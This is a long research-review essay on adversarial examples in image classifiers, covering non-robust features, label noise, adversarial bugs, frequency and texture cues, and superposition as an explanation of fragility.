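The distinction matters for data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with a training set. If the attacker perturbs every training image towards the next category but leaves the correct labels in place, the setup is the fixed-shift experiment with the categories renamed, so the same numbers apply. Nakkiran points out that, with the original 2019 figures, the resulting network would assign 43.7% of test images to the preceding category, calling cats birds and dogs deer. By the same argument, perturbations that exploit only the faults of a single network work poorly as poison. A network trained on correctly labelled images with Nakkiran's L∞ perturbations should still be right about 76% of the time.

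### The adversarial squares

Nakkiran also built a data set with no fragile patterns. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either white (every pixel value near +1) or black (near −1). Each value varies at random by up to 0.1, and one label in ten is wrong. A classifier that adds up the pixel values identifies every image's colour correctly, even if an attacker changes each value by up to 0.9.

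A ResNet18 did much worse after being trained on 10,000 of these squares until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels. Changing each pixel by 0.01, or 1/200 of the distance from black to white, flipped its answer on almost every test image.

The fault comes from memorising the wrong labels. After one pass through the data, the network was still robust. In the remaining 19 passes, it learned to label a few white squares "black" even though they are almost identical to the others, which requires its output to change steeply over very short distances. The random variation in the pixels is also necessary, because without it the mislabelled squares would be identical to the correctly labelled ones and no network could fit both.

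*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) had already described the geometry of a classifier that fits its training data perfectly. Each mislabelled example sits in a small "basin" of points that the classifier gets wrong, and as the data grow, every possible input ends up close to a basin. Real data also contain wrong labels. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found them in both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.

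How much of the vulnerability of real networks this explains is another matter. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a general version. Let η be the share of wrong labels, and let N be the number of balls, each with a radius of half the perturbation budget, that it takes to cover the region where the inputs lie. If the training set has at least

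(8N / η) · log(2N / δ)

examples, then with probability 1 − δ an attacker can fool any classifier that fits all of them on at least a quarter of inputs. This holds for every kind of classifier and every training method. The trouble is N. For images the size of MNIST digits and a budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal put the required number of examples at around 10⁷⁸⁴, whereas label noise visibly harms networks trained on 50,000. They also prove that the theorem can't be improved much without further assumptions, so the networks or the way they learn must amplify the effect. And in their experiments, the mistakes of human labellers did less damage than the same number of random errors. The squares, whose errors are random, are therefore a proof that a network can be fragile when the data are not, and a poor guide to how often that happens with photographs.

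Nakkiran avoids the formal definition of a non-robust feature that Ilyas and colleagues use. Under that definition every data set has non-robust features, because for any robust feature there is a fragile function that agrees with it on all the data. The overfitted network's output would count as one, provided it is usually right about ordinary squares. Nakkiran's claim is instead about the geometry of the data, in which the black and white squares lie far apart.

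Engstrom and colleagues accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist, and they see Nakkiran's result as support for their account. If perturbations transfer because networks share useful features, then a new network should learn nothing from perturbations that don't transfer, which is what Nakkiran found. The proportion of each kind remained an open question.

### How common are such faults?

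Crawford and colleagues tried to measure the proportion. They use "adversarial bug" for an adversarial example that neither adds nor removes a feature of the data, and they look for bugs by asking other networks. For each attacked network they train four more with the same architecture and the same procedure, starting from different random weights, and average the four outputs. Write f̃ for this average, x for the original image and x′ for the perturbed one. The measure is

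JS_Δ = JS( f̃(x), f̃(x′) ) / ρ

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are the same and grows as they diverge. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the outputs for two unaltered images, one from the true category and one from the target category. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the other networks' outputs as much as replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog would. A score near 0 means that those outputs barely change, so the attack has exploited something peculiar to the network it was designed to fool.

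Suppose there are only two categories, and the four networks normally give the right one a probability of 95%. A perturbation that lowers this to 90% scores just under 0.10. One that lowers it to 80% scores about 0.24, even though the networks still clearly favour the right answer. So 0.10, the loosest cut-off that Crawford and colleagues report, is quite a strict limit on what counts as a bug.

They ran 100-step targeted PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 networks and kept the successful ones. "Bugs" below means successful attacks that score under 0.10.

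| L∞ budget | Ordinary network: accuracy under attack | Ordinary network: bugs | Adversarially trained network: accuracy under attack | Adversarially trained network: bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

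With a cut-off of 0.01, the share at 1/255 is 23.1%, so the level depends heavily on the cut-off, but the decline does not. The share also falls on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a fault often takes a smaller change than altering a feature, and that PGD switches to altering features once the budget is large enough. After adversarial training, the same pattern appears at larger budgets.

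These figures cover only the adversarial examples that PGD finds. At 8/255, only 0.2% of the ordinary attacks on an ordinary network are bugs, yet Nakkiran's method succeeded on 98.6% of images at the same budget. Bugs still exist at larger budgets, but PGD rarely finds them, probably because it follows the gradient of the loss, which training has shaped mainly around predictive features.

The measure could also overstate the role of features at the largest budgets, because it counts any change in the four networks' output, including changes caused by damage to the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that in transfer tests generally, a perturbation of 16/255 can lower the accuracy of many models simply by spoiling the image, even if the models share no weakness.

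Crawford and colleagues have a second piece of evidence that doesn't depend on other networks. The attacked network was trained on images that were randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and shifted in colour, which teaches a network to rely on patterns that survive such changes. The team made adversarial examples at 16/255 and then applied the same random changes to them. The network still gave the target label to 95.1% of the examples made with ordinary PGD, but to only 3.9% of those made with Nakkiran's method. It went back to the true label for 85.7% of the Nakkiran examples. This happens because those examples sit at the bottom of a narrow, steep dip in the loss, and a slight shift is enough to leave it, whereas the dips around ordinary adversarial examples are about as wide as those around natural images.

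If narrow dips are the problem, training that flattens them should remove bugs without changing the fragile features. Sharpness-aware minimisation does this by looking for weights at which the loss stays low even when all the weights shift a little. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, and at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average change needed to alter the features stayed at 0.013 per pixel value, or about three brightness levels, compared with 0.051, or thirteen levels, for the adversarially trained network. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore reduced the bugs without making the features less fragile, which I think is the best evidence that the two weaknesses are separate.

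### Why "robustified" data did not give robust networks

The same measure settles a dispute about the robustified training set, whose images Ilyas and colleagues had matched to a robust network. At 8/255, an ordinary network trained on such images scored 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) concluded from a similar gap that robust features are not enough and that part of the vulnerability lies in the model. If the robustified images contained only robust features, the attacks that still succeed would have to exploit bugs.

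Most adversarial examples are not just faults of a single network. At 8/255, only 9.6% of successful attacks on this network scored under 0.10, so the great majority worked through fragile features, which the procedure was supposed to have removed. As a check, Crawford and colleagues used the same matching procedure to build another training set from the new network. The resulting images looked like their random starting pictures, as they do when the source is an ordinary network.

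Their explanation is that robust features are often made up of many fragile ones. Suppose a robust feature is the average of 100 measurements, each of size 0.5. Cancelling one measurement takes a perturbation of length 0.5, but cancelling all of them takes one of length 5. An image that contains the average also contains the individual measurements, and ordinary training does not stop a network from relying on a few of them.

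Part of the apparent robustness also came from the attack failing. In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) trained four kinds of network on a robustified set and attacked them at 8/255. Accuracy ranged from 7.35% to 52.91% under 20-step PGD, but never exceeded 0.40% under AutoAttack. The networks had become so confident on the images they classified correctly that the gradient, which PGD uses to find adversarial examples, almost vanished. The 2019 figures for small L2 budgets hold up better. Li and colleagues measured 18.93% with AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the original 21.85%.

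This weakens one part of the 2019 interpretation. Engstrom and colleagues had used the robustified set as a counterexample to the idea that some component of ordinary training makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. The counterexample still holds at 3/255, where changing only the images raised accuracy under attack from 3.7% to 42.2%, but it does not hold at 8/255. One can also no longer say that the procedure removes the non-robust features from a data set. The fixed-shift result does not depend on the robustified images, so the evidence that fragile features are useful is unaffected.

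### A third possibility: artifacts

The four networks used for JS_Δ share an architecture, a data set and a training method. If that combination always produces a certain fault, all four networks will have it, and the measure will count it as a feature of the data. This is a realistic worry. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that, for clustered data, training can produce a fragile network even though robust networks that classify the data correctly exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) looks for the cause in superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, which would also be a property of networks in general.

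In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) uses the term "artifacts" for regular, often predictive patterns that arise from the interaction between the world and whatever is detecting it. A lens flare, for example, gives real information about where the light sources are, but the streak is not in the scene, and a different lens would produce a different one.

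The Gibbs phenomenon is another of Buckner's examples. It appears when a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and +1 is approximated by adding up sine waves. With five waves, the sum rises to about 1.18 just after an upward jump, although the signal never exceeds 1. With 125 waves, the peak is still about 1.18 but much closer to the jump. This overshoot is systematic and marks the position of the jump very well, so it can help someone locate the jumps, but anyone measuring the signal's height has to correct for it. Whether an artifact is a nuisance therefore depends on the purpose and on knowing where it comes from.

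Buckner connects this with an old puzzle about induction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" as green before a certain future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so past observations alone don't justify expecting emeralds to be green rather than blue after that date. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has given people a sense of similarity that picks out properties worth relying on. Networks have no such history and may use patterns that no person would ever have considered, but Buckner argues that this doesn't make the patterns bad guides. Birds with a fourth type of colour receptor see real contrasts in plumage that people miss, so people's inability to see a pattern doesn't show that it is an artifact.

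The fixed-shift experiment also cannot show that a pattern is *not* an artifact. The network that makes the perturbations and the network that learns from them are both image classifiers trained on labelled photographs, so they could share artifacts that help classify new images. Similarly, two cameras with the same kind of lens produce the same flare, and the flare in either camera's pictures can be used to work out where the sun was. The experiment does rule out noise, because noise would not help with new images.

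### What would show a pattern to be an artifact?

Buckner suggests approaching the same question with many different methods, as sociologists do when they don't fully trust any of their surveys. A pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be a product of any one. Li and colleagues did something similar with images matched to an ordinary supervised network, which contain its fragile features. They trained new networks on these images without labels in three ways: by learning which altered copies come from the same picture, by filling in missing patches, and by removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations, divided its accuracy by what the same method achieves on ordinary images, and took the worst result across these methods and supervised training. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.307 for the fragile features and 0.791 for the robust ones.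 Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks with the same architecture that had learned in different ways.

Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, which would make them artifacts in Buckner's sense. The transfer result supports this. The training result is harder to interpret, because the images mostly look like their random starting pictures. A method that learns without labels is unlikely to pick out a faint pattern when a visible frog accounts for far more of the image. It could miss the pattern even if the pattern were a real property of ships.

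Finding the cause is more conclusive, when possible. Some early image generators produced pictures with a faint checkerboard pattern. Researchers traced it to the step size the network used to enlarge images, and they reduced or removed the pattern by changing the enlargement method. If changing only the detector changes a pattern, the detector causes at least part of it.

Buckner's other test is intervention. On sunny days, a forest on Buckner's cycling route in Germany reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged shimmer that spreads across the field of vision. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but treating the migraine would not have changed the trees. For a classifier, one has to intervene on the thing in the picture. Editing the image is the wrong kind of intervention, since painting whiskers on a photograph doesn't change the animal.

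A network might detect pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by a fragile pattern. If a hospital scans the same patient on two machines and the pattern appears on only one, it comes at least partly from the machine. If the hospital scans the patient on one machine before and after recovery and the pattern fades as the lungs clear, it tracks the disease, whether or not a radiologist can see it. A pattern that comes from the machine might still help to sort images within one hospital, perhaps because the sickest patients all go to the same scanner, but a hospital that knew this would not rely on the pattern after replacing the equipment.

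## What do the patterns that networks use look like?

The fixed-shift experiment shows that perturbations can teach a network about cats and ships, but it doesn't show what the perturbations depict. A perturbation for an ordinary network looks like coloured static. The common explanation that networks use fine detail people overlook is partly right.

### Coarse and fine detail

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, from broad bands that cross the whole picture to stripes one pixel wide. The number of stripes that fit across the picture is the pattern's spatial frequency. Low frequencies make up the large areas of light and colour, and high frequencies make up grain, fine texture and the sharpness of edges. A low-pass filter blurs the picture by keeping only the low frequencies, while a high-pass filter keeps only the fine detail.

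Take a row of eight pixels with the values

52, 48, 52, 48, 102, 98, 102, 98.

A person sees a dark half and a light half. A filter that keeps only the finest stripes leaves

+2, −2, +2, −2, +2, −2, +2, −2,

which looks like plain grey on a screen. If this alternation appeared only in pictures of frogs, a network could use it to recognise frogs. It would also be a non-robust feature, because an attacker who may change each value by eight levels can easily reverse it. Photographs contain much less high-frequency than low-frequency content, so a small perturbation can outweigh what is there.

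Real photographs contain useful information of this kind. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs after extreme filtering. With only the high frequencies left, the pictures were nearly invisible until the researchers amplified their contrast, yet the networks classified more than 50% of them correctly. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would give 0.1%. Accuracy was still above 30% when only the lowest frequencies were left and the pictures were blobs of colour.

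These networks had no other information to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show what a network uses when it has the whole image. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) examined an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They show eight test images that the network classified correctly both whole and from the high-frequency part alone, which people can barely see. The network misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original to a person. Wang, Wu and colleagues selected these images, so the examples show that such cases exist but not that they are common.

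Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that coarse content matters more. They trained networks on filtered CIFAR-10 images and tested them on ordinary ones. Training on low frequencies gave between 61.7% and 77.1% accuracy, depending on the cut-off. Training on high frequencies gave 20.0% at the mildest cut-off and about 9% to 13% at the others, close to the 10% expected from guessing. These results are compatible with the ImageNet result because Yin and colleagues filtered their test images too. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the test images contained strong low-frequency content that was absent from the high-frequency training images, and this could have outweighed whatever the networks had learned about fine detail. High frequencies can therefore be informative without being enough to classify a normal photograph.

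Ordinary training also starts with the coarse content. After one pass through the data, the CIFAR-10 network could classify about 40% of the training images from their lowest frequencies alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that it learns finer detail later, to fit the remaining images.

### Attacks at every frequency

Non-robust features lie in coarse patterns as well as fine detail, so blurring is not a good defence. Several groups proposed JPEG compression because it discards high frequencies, and Yin and colleagues explain why it fails. They measured how much of each frequency PGD perturbations contain. For an ordinary network, the amounts were roughly equal, so the perturbations had a lot of fine detail compared with a photograph, but also plenty of coarse content.

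They also added striped patterns to CIFAR-10 images, one at a time and all with the same overall strength, and measured the errors. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. On ImageNet, one well-chosen striped pattern reduced accuracy to below 10%. The stripes were visible, but the object was still recognisable.

Blurring filters, which remove high frequencies, stop many standard attacks, but they do so by masking the gradient that the attacks follow, according to AIhub's *high frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks* (2020). The weakness remains, so an attacker who knows about the filter can look for a perturbation that survives it.

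Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, measured which frequencies in adversarial examples cause networks to make errors. They blurred adversarial examples heavily, then restored the finer frequencies step by step, testing the network each time. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks had almost the same accuracy on heavily blurred adversarial examples as on ordinary images blurred the same way. As detail returned, accuracy on the adversarial examples rose to about 40%, because the objects became clearer, and then fell to zero as the rest of the perturbation returned. The middle and high frequencies therefore contained most of the attack.

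The result was different for vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. For these networks, the gap was already 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies, and the low and middle frequencies caused much of the damage. The pattern was the same on two other image collections and with four attack methods.

Chen and colleagues recommend filtering out the middle and high frequencies to protect convolutional networks. I think their results support this only against an attacker who doesn't expect the filter. They computed the perturbations for unfiltered networks and blurred them afterwards, so the experiment shows which frequencies an unrestricted attack changes, but not that the other frequencies are safe. Even in this favourable case, accuracy reached only about 40%.

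Adversarial training shifts a network's vulnerability to coarser detail. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations for an adversarially trained model were concentrated in the low frequencies, much as photographs are. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by swapping parts of the spectrum between adversarial and ordinary images. The low and middle frequencies of the adversarial image caused most of the errors in such a model.

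Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on images that are not adversarial. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, which mostly changes low frequencies, Yin and colleagues' robust model was 72.6% accurate, while their ordinary model was 90.0% accurate. With one common type of random noise, the robust model did better, at 82.8% against 67.7%. Adversarial training evidently makes a network rely more on coarse content, which makes it more vulnerable when that content changes.

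### Texture and shape

Another common description, that networks recognise textures and people recognise shapes, is incomplete, and non-robust features may not simply be textures. The description comes from a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who used a neural network to repaint pictures so that, for example, a cat's outline was filled with elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly answered "elephant".

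Later work has weakened the evidence. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the repainting covered the background as well as the object, so the texture took up more of the image than the shape did. In addition, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the pictures are hard to recognise at all. When convolutional networks could choose from all their usual categories, they named the shape for 4% of the pictures and the texture for 21%. The standard test restricts the categories they can choose from, which raises these figures to 20% and 30%. Its score measures how the correct answers divide between shape and texture, so it doesn't show how often a network recognised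 neither.

Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate pictures for each cue, either a clean shape or a patch of pure texture. ResNet-50's texture share was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49, or no preference, on the new one. But they had chosen categories in which networks and people could recognise both cues, so a score near one half is partly a result of the design. Differences between networks' scores on this test are more informative than the scores themselves.

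On the old test, adversarial training appeared to shift networks strongly towards shape, but on the new test, 12 adversarially trained networks showed no significant shift in either direction. Adversarial training suppresses non-robust features, so if these were mostly textures, it should have shifted the networks towards shape on the new test too.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how accurate networks and people remained. The 20 people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. To disrupt shape, the researchers cut each picture into tiles and shuffled them. Nine large tiles destroy the overall outline, and 36 small ones also break up the parts. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping the edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the original pictures.

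| Observer | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (a ViT trained on images with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when shuffling image tiles broke up the small parts of objects than when their texture was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. However, shuffling also creates artificial edges between the tiles, which may themselves confuse a network. The same architecture with modern training did much better, so the weakness isn't inherent to convolutional networks. Local shape isn't always the main cue, since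 networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour.

Models trained with language now favour shape over texture in most tests. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found this preference in vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and showed that changing the wording of the question could shift their answers towards texture. Kim and colleagues found a shape preference in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and in DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image encoders still mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and that guidance from language during training reduces this tendency.

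A model that prefers shape may still use different detail from a person. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another and asked people and models what the result showed. People named the low-frequency object in 79.5% of their valid answers. None of the current open-weight vision-language models in the study did so more than 61.0% of the time, and the two Gemma-4 models chose the high-frequency object more often than not.

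Explicitly asking the models for low-frequency or high-frequency answers helped only somewhat. Gavrikov and colleagues then trained a few extra inputs for the image encoders of two models, leaving the models themselves unchanged. These inputs raised the share of low-frequency answers to about 99% and, in separate runs, the share of high-frequency answers to 87% or more. So the models could use both kinds of detail, but they gave more weight to fine detail than people do. This kind of test shows which cue a model follows when the two conflict, but they seldom conflict in ordinary photographs.

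### The fragile features of a linear classifier

Frequency and texture describe images in general. Looking at a non-robust feature directly requires a model whose features are simple enough to be written down. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) used linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values. The weights have the same layout as an image, so they can be displayed as one.

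Let a be the list of weights, and let s be the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data. Dividing by s gives the feature a variance of 1. Under an attack with an L2 budget of ε, its usefulness becomes

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖ / s,

where ‖a‖ is the length of the list of weights. The first term is the ordinary usefulness, and the second is what the attacker can take away. A feature is fragile if its weighted sum varies little from image to image, because s is then small. Feature B in the earlier example has a usefulness of 0.98 and s = 0.102. A budget of 0.2 takes away 0.2 / 0.102 = 1.96, which leaves the −0.98 found before.

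Goh split the variation among the CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs into its principal patterns, ordered from the one along which the pictures vary most to the one along which they vary least. Each pattern is a linear feature. The high-frequency patterns were both less robust and less useful than the coarse ones. No single pattern stood out as useful but fragile, though the theory of non-robust features seems to require one.

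Goh obtained such a feature by adding many weak ones together. Suppose 100 fragile features are uncorrelated with one another and each has a usefulness of 0.05. Their sum agrees with the label by 100 × 0.05 = 5 on average and has a standard deviation of √100 = 10. Rescaling the sum to a standard deviation of 1 gives it a usefulness of 0.5, ten times that of each part. If the 100 patterns vary equally across the data, the attacker's term is the same for the sum as for each part, so the sum is just as fragile.

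According to Goh, this feature is closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. It also suggests why non-robust features are hard to recognise. Someone who looked at the 100 patterns one by one would find nothing that distinguishes a truck from a frog, because almost all the evidence is in their combination. Deep networks are not linear, so this feature is only a model of what theirs might be like.

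### Small parts of recognisable things

A fragile feature might be a small piece of something people know well. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) gives a dog's nose and a cat's whiskers as examples. Each is a good clue to the animal but covers few pixels, so a small perturbation can change it. Fragile features might instead respond to artifacts of the data set that have nothing to do with the visible animal.

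To test this, they trained networks on perturbed images with shuffled category names, much like the fixed-shift set, then tested the networks on images matched to a robust model. If the fragile features were unrelated artifacts, only the robust features would predict the label in the test images. The networks had learned to link those features to the wrong categories, so they should score below chance.

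Accuracy was mostly above chance. On a version of ImageNet with nine categories, it ranged from 21.8% to 24.4%, depending on how robust the source model was, compared with 11.1% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 11.1% to 14.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The CIFAR-10 margin is small, but the robust features lowered the scores, so the figures understate the overlap.

Springer and colleagues conclude that at least some fragile features respond to the same things in an image as robust features do. Crawford and colleagues later found that images matched to a robust network still contain many fragile features, which supports the same conclusion. Neither result shows how many fragile features do this, and neither identifies a feature in a network that responds to a nose or a whisker.

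### Shapes that appear when perturbations are averaged

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* offers more direct evidence of recognisable content. The paper's hypothesis is that each network's perturbation contains part of a meaningful pattern, obscured by noise that differs between networks. Averaging perturbations from many networks should therefore reduce the noise and keep the pattern. If the noise is independent across 270 networks, for example, averaging reduces it to about a sixteenth (1/√270) of its original level and leaves anything the perturbations share at full strength.

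1. Take an ImageNet photograph, and make ten copies with a little random noise added to each.
2. Attack each copy separately on each of 270 networks with different architectures, looking for any wrong answer.
3. Average the 2,700 perturbations.
4. Increase the contrast of the result so that people can see it.

The researchers did this for 200 photographs from 20 categories. Twelve people labelled each average with one of the 20 categories. For one of the attack methods, they named the original photograph's category 80.7% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. The shapes also appeared without the random noise in step 1, though less clearly, so the noise did not create them.

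The perturbations of a single network gave no such result, but only VGG-16, a neural network, labelled them, and people did not. VGG-16 did no better than chance. It identified between 38% and 56% of the averaged perturbations, well below the human score, so it may have missed structure in the single-network perturbations that people would have noticed.

The averaged perturbations usually show the object already in the photograph, with light and dark reversed. For example, a perturbation for a picture of a shark contains a faint negative of the shark, which lowers the contrast of the features that identify it. When every pixel value was changed by 0.02, or about five brightness levels, the averaged perturbations lowered the mean accuracy of four other networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Perturbations from a single ResNet-50 lowered it only to 63.3%.

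Most of this effect came from the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline. Applying only that part lowered accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%. Applying only the background part left accuracy between 60.6% and 69.0%, although it covered a larger area. This doesn't prove that the recognisable shape fools the networks, because the part inside the outline also includes every other change made there.

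Targeted attacks, which the mislabelled training sets rely on, gave weaker evidence. When the target was similar to the original, the average of the networks' changes added plausible features of the target. A hen changed towards a cock gained a larger, redder crest, and a Siamese cat changed towards a tiger gained orange fur and stripes. Between very different categories, such as a car and a snake, the changes tended to cancel out. There are many ways to make a car slightly more like a snake, and the networks apparently used different ones. The fixed-shift experiment included many pairs this different, so its perturbations may not have contained hidden pictures of their targets.

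### How much of the noise comes from the display

Part of the static comes from the attack itself. PGD with an L∞ budget keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the entries for four neighbouring pixels are 0.90, 0.80, 0.01 and −0.02. The first two pixels affect the network's output much more than the last two, but one step of two levels changes the four by +2, +2, +2 and −2, so they all show up equally strongly in the displayed pattern. Filling the range of a screen also requires amplifying a perturbation of eight levels about 16 times, which makes the irrelevant speckle more visible.

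The even spectrum that Yin and colleagues measured comes from the perturbation itself, not from how it is displayed. White noise also has an even spectrum. But a spectrum measures only how much of each striped pattern an image contains, not where the stripes lie, which is called their phase. Gavrikov and colleagues combined the spectrum of one photograph with the phase of another, and people named the object in the photograph that supplied the phase 97.4% of the time. A perturbation can therefore have the same spectrum as noise and still contain a meaningful arrangement of stripes.

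For an ordinary network, "noise-like" fairly describes a single perturbation's appearance and spectrum, but it describes the content poorly. Averaging perturbations cancels out the differences between networks and makes some of that content recognisable. Goh's sums of weak patterns suggest that the rest may be informative without resembling anything, in which case a better display would not make it recognisable.

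## What inside a network makes small perturbations so powerful?

In a linear classifier, thousands of tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in one score. A deep network computes many features between the pixels and the answer, and small changes to these features may also add up because the network stores them along overlapping directions. A perturbation could then raise the "cat" score by slightly activating a hundred features that have little to do with cats. Toy models behave this way, but the evidence from real image classifiers is much weaker.

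### More features than dimensions

A layer with m neurons outputs m numbers, which we can treat as a point in m-dimensional space. Here a feature means a direction in that space, and the further the output lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the argument needs only some features to be directions, and that there are counterexamples to the claim that all of them are.

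A space with m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet scores 1,000 categories from 512 numbers, so some of its category directions cannot be at right angles to each other. Representing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition.

The simplest case is two features, A and B, that share a single number h. The network stores A as a positive value of h and B as a negative one. It can then read A as max(0, h) and B as max(0, −h) using ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. This works as long as only one feature is present. If both are present at full strength, they cancel out and both readings are zero. But if each occurs in 1% of images, independently of the other, both occur in only one image in 10,000, so the network saves a dimension and the features rarely interfere.

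The saving depends on the features being sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. But an attacker can activate features in combinations that almost never occur in photographs.

### How interference adds up

Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and let aᵢ be the feature's strength in a given image. The layer's output h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. To read feature j, the network measures how far h extends along vⱼ:

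vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The first term is the strength of feature j itself. The rest is interference, the unwanted contribution of the other features. The overlap vⱼ · vᵢ is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. This takes only one feature too many: the 100 others can be at right angles in a space of 100 dimensions, with the target along the diagonal between them. In an ordinary image, perhaps two of the others are present at a strength of 1, which adds 0.2 to the target's readout. The network can remove this by subtracting 0.2 and applying a ReLU. Now let an attacker raise every feature, including the target, by 0.05. The readout rises by

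0.05 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.55,

whereas it would rise by only 0.05 if the directions were all at right angles. Each of the other features contributes just 0.005, but together they easily exceed the 0.2 that the network subtracts.

The elevenfold gain assumes a separate limit on each feature, as in an L∞ budget, so changing the other 100 features doesn't reduce how far the attacker can change the target. An L2 budget instead limits the total length of the change, which is about 0.50 when 101 features each rise by 0.05. Without interference, an attacker could use all of that length on the target and raise its readout by 0.50. With interference, the best attack of the same length raises the target by 0.36 and each of the others by 0.036, which raises the readout by 0.71. Interference therefore increases the attack's effect by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4. If a network spreads k features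 evenly over m dimensions, the best gain under an L2 budget is √(k/m), which is about 2.2 for five features per dimension.

An attacker on an image classifier can change features only by changing pixels, and the formula does not show how far a given pixel change moves each feature. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the effect compounds across layers. Features that an attack activates in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can interfere again. For example, if each of ten layers multiplied the effect by 1.4, it would grow about 30-fold, though real layers may amplify it much more or cancel it.

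### Toy models with adjustable superposition

To test whether superposition makes networks fragile, one has to change the amount of superposition and measure the result. Gorton and Lewis did this with small networks whose inputs are the features themselves. Each network receives 100 numbers, compresses them into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition through the data. A network does best to represent only a few features when all of them are present in every input, but it can represent many more when most are usually absent. They trained 30 networks, with between 100% and 10% of the features active at a time. They measured superposition as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units, which is roughly the number of features per dimension because a learned direction has a length of about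 1. Their attacks could change an input by an L2 distance of up to a tenth of the average input's length. The attacks aimed to increase reconstruction error, since these networks do not classify anything.

Fragility rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks built directly from the weights. Ordinary gradient attacks showed one clear exception. Fragility dropped when the features settled into opposite pairs, like A and B above, so the arrangement of the features evidently matters as well as their number. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the drop, but it probably happens because activating one member of a pair can only push the other's readout below zero, and the ReLU then sets it to zero.

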